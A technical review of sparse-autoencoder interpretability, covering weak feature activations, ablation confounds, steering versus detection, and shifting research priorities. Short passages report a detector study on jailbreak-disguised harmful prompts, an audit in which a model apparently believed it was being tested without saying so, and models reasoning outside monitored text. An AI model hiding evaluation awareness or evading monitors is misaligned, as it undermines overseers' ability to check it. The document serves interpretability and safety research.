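| Gemma 2 2B | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
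| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | −0.001 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

Removing only the part of a feature at right angles to PC1 left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still reproduced 71% to 107% of the damage. This fits the idea that ablation breaks a cancellation. But the figure would also be close to 100% for a feature unrelated to PC1, because nearly all of that feature lies at right angles to PC1.

A more direct test compares the features' separate contributions outside PC1 with their sum. For features aligned with PC1, the squared lengths of the separate contributions totalled 1.9 to 457 times the squared length of the sum, depending on the model. For random sets of features, the ratio was just under 1, so only the aligned features largely cancelled one another.

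Most of these features also have no close match in an SAE retrained from a different random start. In the five most affected models, this was true of 44 to 48 of the top 50 features, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. If the model used a feature's direction, independently trained SAEs should find it more often than that.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the features responsible for this problem fire almost exclusively at the first token, so the problem does not involve faint activations on ordinary text. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on total activation, the type that Templeton and colleagues used, showed no sign of the problem, so it probably does not apply to their code-error feature. For other SAEs, researchers can check how closely a feature aligns with PC1 and whether the feature reappears after retraining.

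### Damage from the edit itself

Running a model on the bare reconstruction does damage of its own, and comparing the result with the unedited reconstruction does not fully correct for this. Let e be the error term and s = f_i d_i the vector that ablation subtracts. Ignoring slopes, dropping both changes the loss by about

½(e + s)ᵀH(e + s) = ½eᵀHe + eᵀHs + ½sᵀHs

The comparison cancels the first term on the right but leaves eᵀHs, which would be absent if the experimenter had kept the error term. Suppose a feature fires at 0.4, the error term has 2 units along the feature's direction, and the curvature in that direction is 0.01. The ablation alone raises the loss by 0.0008, and eᵀHs adds 0.008, ten times as much. If the error had the opposite sign, eᵀHs would subtract 0.008. This term may average out over many tokens, but on any one token it can easily be much larger than the effect of a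 weak activation.

The size of the missing error term does not clearly indicate how much harm its absence does. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that an SAE's reconstruction changes predictions much more than a random shift of equal length. Most of the difference disappeared at layer 6 when the random shifts better matched how real activity varies. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less of the variance than standard ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace its activity at several layers.

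Zero may also be a poor replacement value. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for an attention head or neuron. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the drops in grammatical accuracy from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of about 0.99 in five model families, where average activations were near zero. The correlation was only 0.54 in GPT-2, where the averages were often not near zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), the two methods caused similar losses when applied to five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

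Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for what a replacement value does. Take two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and let a be a neuron's activation on the prompt under study and a′ its activation on the other. Setting the neuron to v gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the average of the two activations and Δ = a′ − a. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other prompt. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to the mean of 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement.

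A sparse feature differs from a neuron because it is normally zero when its concept is absent. If it fires at 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other, zeroing it is a dose of −1 and leaves it at a value the model often receives. The objection to zeroing is therefore weaker for sparse features than for neurons, though it still applies to dense features.

Replacing activity with its average can also raise the loss. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of Llama 3.1 8B's activity with its overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position instead left it at 2.60. The component had to be large at the first token, but its value there hardly had to vary between texts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, even the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

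If the loss comes from the choice of replacement value, it should change greatly when the experimenter sets the activation to a typical value instead of zero. If it comes from the missing error term, it should largely disappear once the experimenter adds the term back.

### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, which might teach it to cope with missing ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation when single attention heads are ablated.

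Compensation may explain why an ablation does little harm, as when Farrell and colleagues ablated a biology feature without changing the model's answer about bats, but it can't explain why an ablation does harm.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose of these neurons and measured how much other components contributed to the correct answer:

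E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a component has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. It opposes the correct answer by 0.3 in the intact model, where λ = 1, and supports the correct answer by 0.2 at λ = 0. The component was responding to the main neurons all along, but comparing only these two values could make it look as if it had started to compensate at λ = 0. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 52 behaved like this, and 16 moved in the same direction as the main neurons.

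If removing a signal also removes opposition that was always there, a small loss correctly measures the signal's net effect and hides no dependence. A true backup, which contributes only when the signal is missing, would hide the model's dependence on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues found evidence favouring the first explanation for this one task, but they did not ablate SAE features.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that on ordinary text each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, in five of seven model families. In some directions the reversal was nearly complete. If the next layer responds to a shift s by adding μs, the remaining shift is (1 + μ)s, which is zero when μ = −1. An activation of 0.4 in a direction where μ is close to −1 would almost disappear one layer later, and so would most of the effect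 of ablating it.

The researchers suggest that layers activate several possible features and later layers suppress those that don't fit the context. SAE features might then fire on irrelevant text because the SAE reads the activations before they are suppressed. This would explain why many weak activations don't match their feature's name, but it also implies that removing them does little harm. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly.

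To look for backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing the main circuit for a task and then looking for components that have become important. The same idea works for two features, A and B:

I = ΔL(A and B) − ΔL(A) − ΔL(B)

If ablating A raises the loss by 0.02, ablating B raises it by 0.03, and ablating both raises it by 0.30, then I = 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.25. A large positive value suggests that A and B can each partly replace the other, but it can also occur because two shifts in the same direction do more damage together.

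The error term can also act as a backup. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tests for this by replacing the whole reconstruction with an average while keeping the error term. If the model can still do the task, the SAE has missed information needed for it.

### Controls that separate the causes

An experimenter could distinguish most of these explanations by testing a single feature on passages without its concept. They would keep the error term and compare full ablation with three other edits: zeroing only the feature's activations below a stated cutoff, zeroing only those above it, and subtracting f_i(x)r instead of f_i(x)d_i, where r is a random unit vector. The random edit shifts the activation vector at every token by the same distance as full ablation.

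| Cause of the loss | Weak activations only | Strong activations only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak activations do useful work | Most of the loss | Little | Little |
| Strong activations serve the task | Little | Most of the loss | Little |
| The feature carries a general signal | Some | Some | Little |
| Any shift of this size does harm | Some | Some | About as much |

The random directions should resemble real activity, since the GPT-2 results show that purely random ones can disturb the model too little. Matching only the number of features is a less strict control. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes subtracting sets of features while keeping the error term, and compares this with subtracting equally many random features, but the random features may fire much more weakly than the ones being tested.

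Weak and strong activations may also interact. Suppose full ablation raises the loss by 1.0, zeroing only the weak activations raises it by 0.1, and zeroing only the strong ones raises it by 0.7. The weak activations account for 0.1 of the increase if the experimenter removes them first and 0.3 if the experimenter removes them last. Their share is best reported as a range, here 10% to 30%.

The loss needs to be measured separately on text with and without the concept, because ablation is supposed to affect the text with it. If the concept appears in 1% of passages, and ablation raises the loss by 1.0 on those and by 0.01 on the rest, the overall rise is about 0.02, half of it from the passages with the concept.

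Passages where the feature never fires provide a further check, because any rise in their loss would point to a fault in the experiment.

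## Can a feature be called interpretable if its weak activations are not?

A name that fits only a feature's strong activations may be enough to predict what the model will do if someone increases the feature's activation. But it is a poor guide to when the feature will fire, and it can't support an explanation of the model's behaviour that depends on the feature firing weakly. People who disagree about whether such a feature is interpretable often have different uses for the name in mind.

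### Do the largest activations matter most?

Templeton and colleagues were encouraged that strong activations were highly specific, because those activations affect the model's behaviour most. Their steering experiments also support calling the features interpretable. They named each feature from text that activated it, then clamped it on prompts where it was inactive, and the effects matched the name. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, for example, the model mentioned a bridge that it would otherwise have left out.

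Recent work on neurons suggests the same. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons inside the MLP blocks of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd (neuron activations, unlike those of SAE features, can be negative). The researchers could describe stronger activations more precisely.

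A 2.9% rise in loss is small for such a large cut, but not negligible. If the loss started at 2 per token, it would rise by 0.058, increasing perplexity by 6%.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about image models. They found that a neuron's highest activation range accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that produce its lower activations are often very different from those that produce its highest.

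The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because "highest" can mean the strongest tenth of activations or a much narrower band. The made-up feature used earlier to compare sampling methods fires on 10,000 tokens at strengths up to 10. If each firing has the average strength of its band, the 50 firings above 8 supply 5% of the total activation, or 18% if activations are squared. The strongest tenth, which is the 1,000 firings above 2, supplies 48%, or 90% if squared. It could therefore be true both that this feature's top examples account for little of its effect and that its strongest tenth accounts for most of it.

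In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert_AIZI accepted that the Golden Gate Bridge feature corresponds to the bridge when it fires very strongly, but worried that the name gives "a false sense of security" about everything else the feature does. This concern would apply even if Templeton and colleagues are right about which activations matter most, because some uses of a feature depend on every activation.

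### Steering and alarms

Clamping a feature to a high value overwrites its weak activations, so their meaning hardly matters. If the made-up feature is clamped to 100, ten times its maximum, it contributes the same amount whether it would otherwise have fired at 0.5, at 8 or not at all.

An alarm has to use the activations as they come. If the alarm goes off whenever the made-up feature fires above a threshold, the results are:

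| Threshold | Alarms | False alarms | Correct firings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 7,465 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 265 | 71% |
| 4 | 400 | 25 | 85% |
| 6 | 150 | 0 | 94% |

Most correct firings, meaning those that fit the feature's name, are weak too, so the alarm misses more of them as the threshold rises. The table also leaves out cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire at all, which no threshold can catch.

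Ablation changes the model's activations every time the feature fires, just as an alarm with no threshold goes off at every firing. But when the feature fires weakly on input unrelated to its concept, ablation makes only a small edit, while the alarm goes off fully.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test much like Robert_AIZI's alarm. They tried to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including some disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). Some of the harmless prompts were also deliberately difficult, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. A detector based on one SAE feature couldn't separate harmful from harmless prompts even in its training data. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier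 trained on the model's whole activity vector, was nearly perfect on both the training data and the new kinds of prompts.

This is strong evidence against using a single feature to detect harmful intent, but it doesn't show that weak activations caused the failures. The best feature may not have activated at all on the harmful prompts it missed, or the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept. The SAE also seems to have left some of the relevant information in its error term, since linear probes trained on its reconstruction did significantly worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activity.

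Neurons show a similar gap between steering and detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons in open models without training on labelled examples. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### When a good name doesn't predict steering

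Steering a feature upward doesn't require its weak activations to be interpretable, but a name that fits its strong activations doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Two features fired on "green" when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Their top examples were similar, and both directly promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

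The features differed in which later features they fed. The one that had no effect was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, steering that feature in the negative direction changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then ran a small test on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to find it. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 with only the top examples, barely better than guessing, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one influenced.

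A larger comparison looked at whole SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. A language model described a sample of features in each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which other passages would activate them. For steering, the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activity while it followed an instruction. Another language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score was the harmonic mean:

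S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a feature gets no credit for making the model talk about cake if it does so in broken sentences.

The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's τ, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and close to zero among those with about 820, but each group had only 15 SAEs. When Wang and colleagues kept only features whose amplification greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved by about half over the best earlier selection method, and the overall correlation disappeared.

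The result is about differences between SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-named of two features in the same SAE is better for steering. The interpretability score also records only whether a feature fires on a passage, not how strongly. Weak activations that don't fit a feature's description could therefore lower its score without affecting steering, which might partly explain why the link between the two is weak. Features with accurate names but little influence on the output could also weaken the link.

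### Explanations that pass through weak activations

The LessWrong commenter thought uninterpreted weak activations were a problem "because of circuits". A circuit is a chain of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often explain one feature by the earlier features that feed into it.

The commenter imagined a feature that is a linear combination of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one for positive sentiment. If the bridge feature fires at 8, we can say that the combined feature is responding to the bridge. If both inputs fire at 1, the combined feature is computed the same way, but we no longer know what the bridge feature's activation represents. It could be another San Francisco landmark, a monument elsewhere or nothing in particular. If we still call it "the bridge" in an explanation, we are using a label that nobody has shown to fit activations this weak.

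This matters more if models often represent things by combining features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. The combination can be precise even though each feature is broad, but an explanation based on it is correct only if both features' labels are accurate at the strengths at which they fire.

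A weak input usually contributes little on its own, so an explanation can leave it out when a few strong inputs dominate, but not when many weak ones add up. Suppose a later feature fires only when its total input exceeds 3, and ten earlier features contribute 0.4 each. The total is 4, so the later feature fires. Removing any one of the ten leaves 3.6, which is still enough, so ten separate ablations would make every input look unimportant. Removing three together leaves 2.8, and the later feature stops firing.

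Tigges and colleagues' result suggests that models don't depend heavily on such sums for most predictions, at least among neurons. But the 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so a few behaviours could still depend entirely on these sums. This matters for circuits because a circuit usually explains one particular behaviour.

Another reply is to interpret a feature by what it does instead of what makes it fire, since a weak activation pushes in the same direction as a strong one. Shone and Dunlap take this approach to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The automatic description of the text that activates it doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.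 In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This answers part of the commenter's objection. If a bridge feature that fires at 1 always makes the model slightly more likely to talk about bridges, we know what it contributes to the next step of the circuit. But we still don't know why it fired, so the explanation is incomplete. The green features also suggest that a direction's immediate effects on words may not reveal what it does through later layers.

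### Ignoring everything below half the maximum

Robert_AIZI suggests treating a feature as off below about 50% of its maximum activation, which would make a list of active features much easier to read. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would appear only when the model was, in his words, "strongly thinking about" the bridge, and the feature's name would nearly always be right.

However, the list would leave out a lot of activation. For the made-up feature, with a maximum of 10, the cutoff would be 5. Between 150 and 400 of its 10,000 firings would still count, and they carry only 13% to 28% of its total activation. The rest would move from the reconstruction to the error term, so the names would be more reliable because they would explain less of the activation.

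How much would be left on a typical token has to be measured. Robert_AIZI proposed plotting the share of tokens on which at least one feature fires above a given percentage of its maximum, for every percentage from 0 to 100. If most tokens had no feature above half its maximum, the list would usually be empty. The cutoff is also sensitive to outliers, as evenly spaced intervals are. A single activation of 40 would raise it to 20, and the made-up feature would then count as off on every other token.

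This kind of cutoff is reasonable for a display, especially one that also shows how much activity it hides. But the circuits argument still applies, because later layers receive the activations that the reader no longer sees.

### Does a band of activation have its own meaning?

Researchers can give weak activations a separate name instead of discarding them. Haider and colleagues argue that a concept corresponds to a range of a unit's activations, not to the whole unit. They report that restricting edits to such a range helps with both steering and removing concepts.

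*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) applies a similar idea to image models. The method divides a neuron's activations into clusters by strength and finds a label for each. In some networks the labels became more specific as activations rose, from general ones like "building" or "sky" to more complex objects. Lower activations often fell on the area around the object that caused the higher ones. The researchers called the labels of some other clusters "unspecialized", meaning that the neuron did not seem to respond to any specific concept in that range of activations.

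Labeling each activation band separately can describe a feature more accurately, but it doesn't make the feature monosemantic. In the image study, a neuron counts as free of polysemanticity only if the labels of all its clusters are related. By that standard, a feature that fires weakly on buildings and strongly on cathedrals may pass, but one that fires weakly on recipes and strongly on code errors fails, even if its activations divide neatly into bands. Calling the second feature monosemantic because each band has one meaning would apply the word to a feature within a given activation range instead of to the feature as a whole.

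The change isn't empty, because it can fail a test. If two concepts produce the same activation, no choice of intervals will separate them, and the separability scores reported earlier show that such overlap is common. There is also a question about whether the model itself treats bands differently. A later component that simply multiplies the activation by a weight can't respond to the range from 2 to 4 without responding even more to 8. A few neurons together could do it. With f for the activation, the sum

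ReLU(f − 2) − 2 ReLU(f − 3) + ReLU(f − 4)

is 1 when f is 3, and 0 when f is below 2 or above 4. Later layers could therefore use a band as a signal of its own. Range masking doesn't test whether they do, because it would do harm whether later layers used the band separately or just added up everything they received.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead. A weak activation could then come from a concept with a small weight, a faint instance of one with a large weight, or several concepts at once. Hedging produces similar combinations in SAE features. This description no longer gives each unit a single name, but unlike a set of bands, it predicts how strongly the unit should fire when several of its concepts occur together.

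### What researchers now ask of interpretability

Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a true set of concepts inside a model, partly because of problems such as absorption and small activations that don't seem interpretable. They also question whether such a set exists. But an approximate account may be enough to debug a model or catch it deceiving someone, so they think SAEs should be judged by whether they help with tasks like these. After their disappointing results on harmful requests and similar results elsewhere, they made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. The features had quickly exposed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and a detector could have learned these differences instead of harmfulness.

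They also weighted each feature's interpretability score by how often it fires when computing the average. The usual method gives every feature equal weight, so a feature that fires constantly and makes little sense hardly affects the result. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90. The weighted average is about 0.51, which better describes what someone would see on a typical token. Robert_AIZI's complaint about the examples for a single feature applies here to a whole dictionary.

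*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the DeepMind team had made a broader change of direction, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, with measurable tests of progress.

Others have gone back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons and can study most networks directly, without first training an SAE. Using neurons avoids the reconstruction error and any mixing that SAE training introduces, but the question about weak activations remains. Tigges and colleagues'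 descriptions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron, but this was for its strong activations.

A third approach uses no dictionary of named features, so it has no weak activations to name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But a description may leave out something faint in the vector, because the omission adds little to the error in rebuilding it. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful.

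Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Monitoring a model's internal activity instead is a form of detection, so a weak activation that no one has interpreted can lead to a false alarm or a missed warning.
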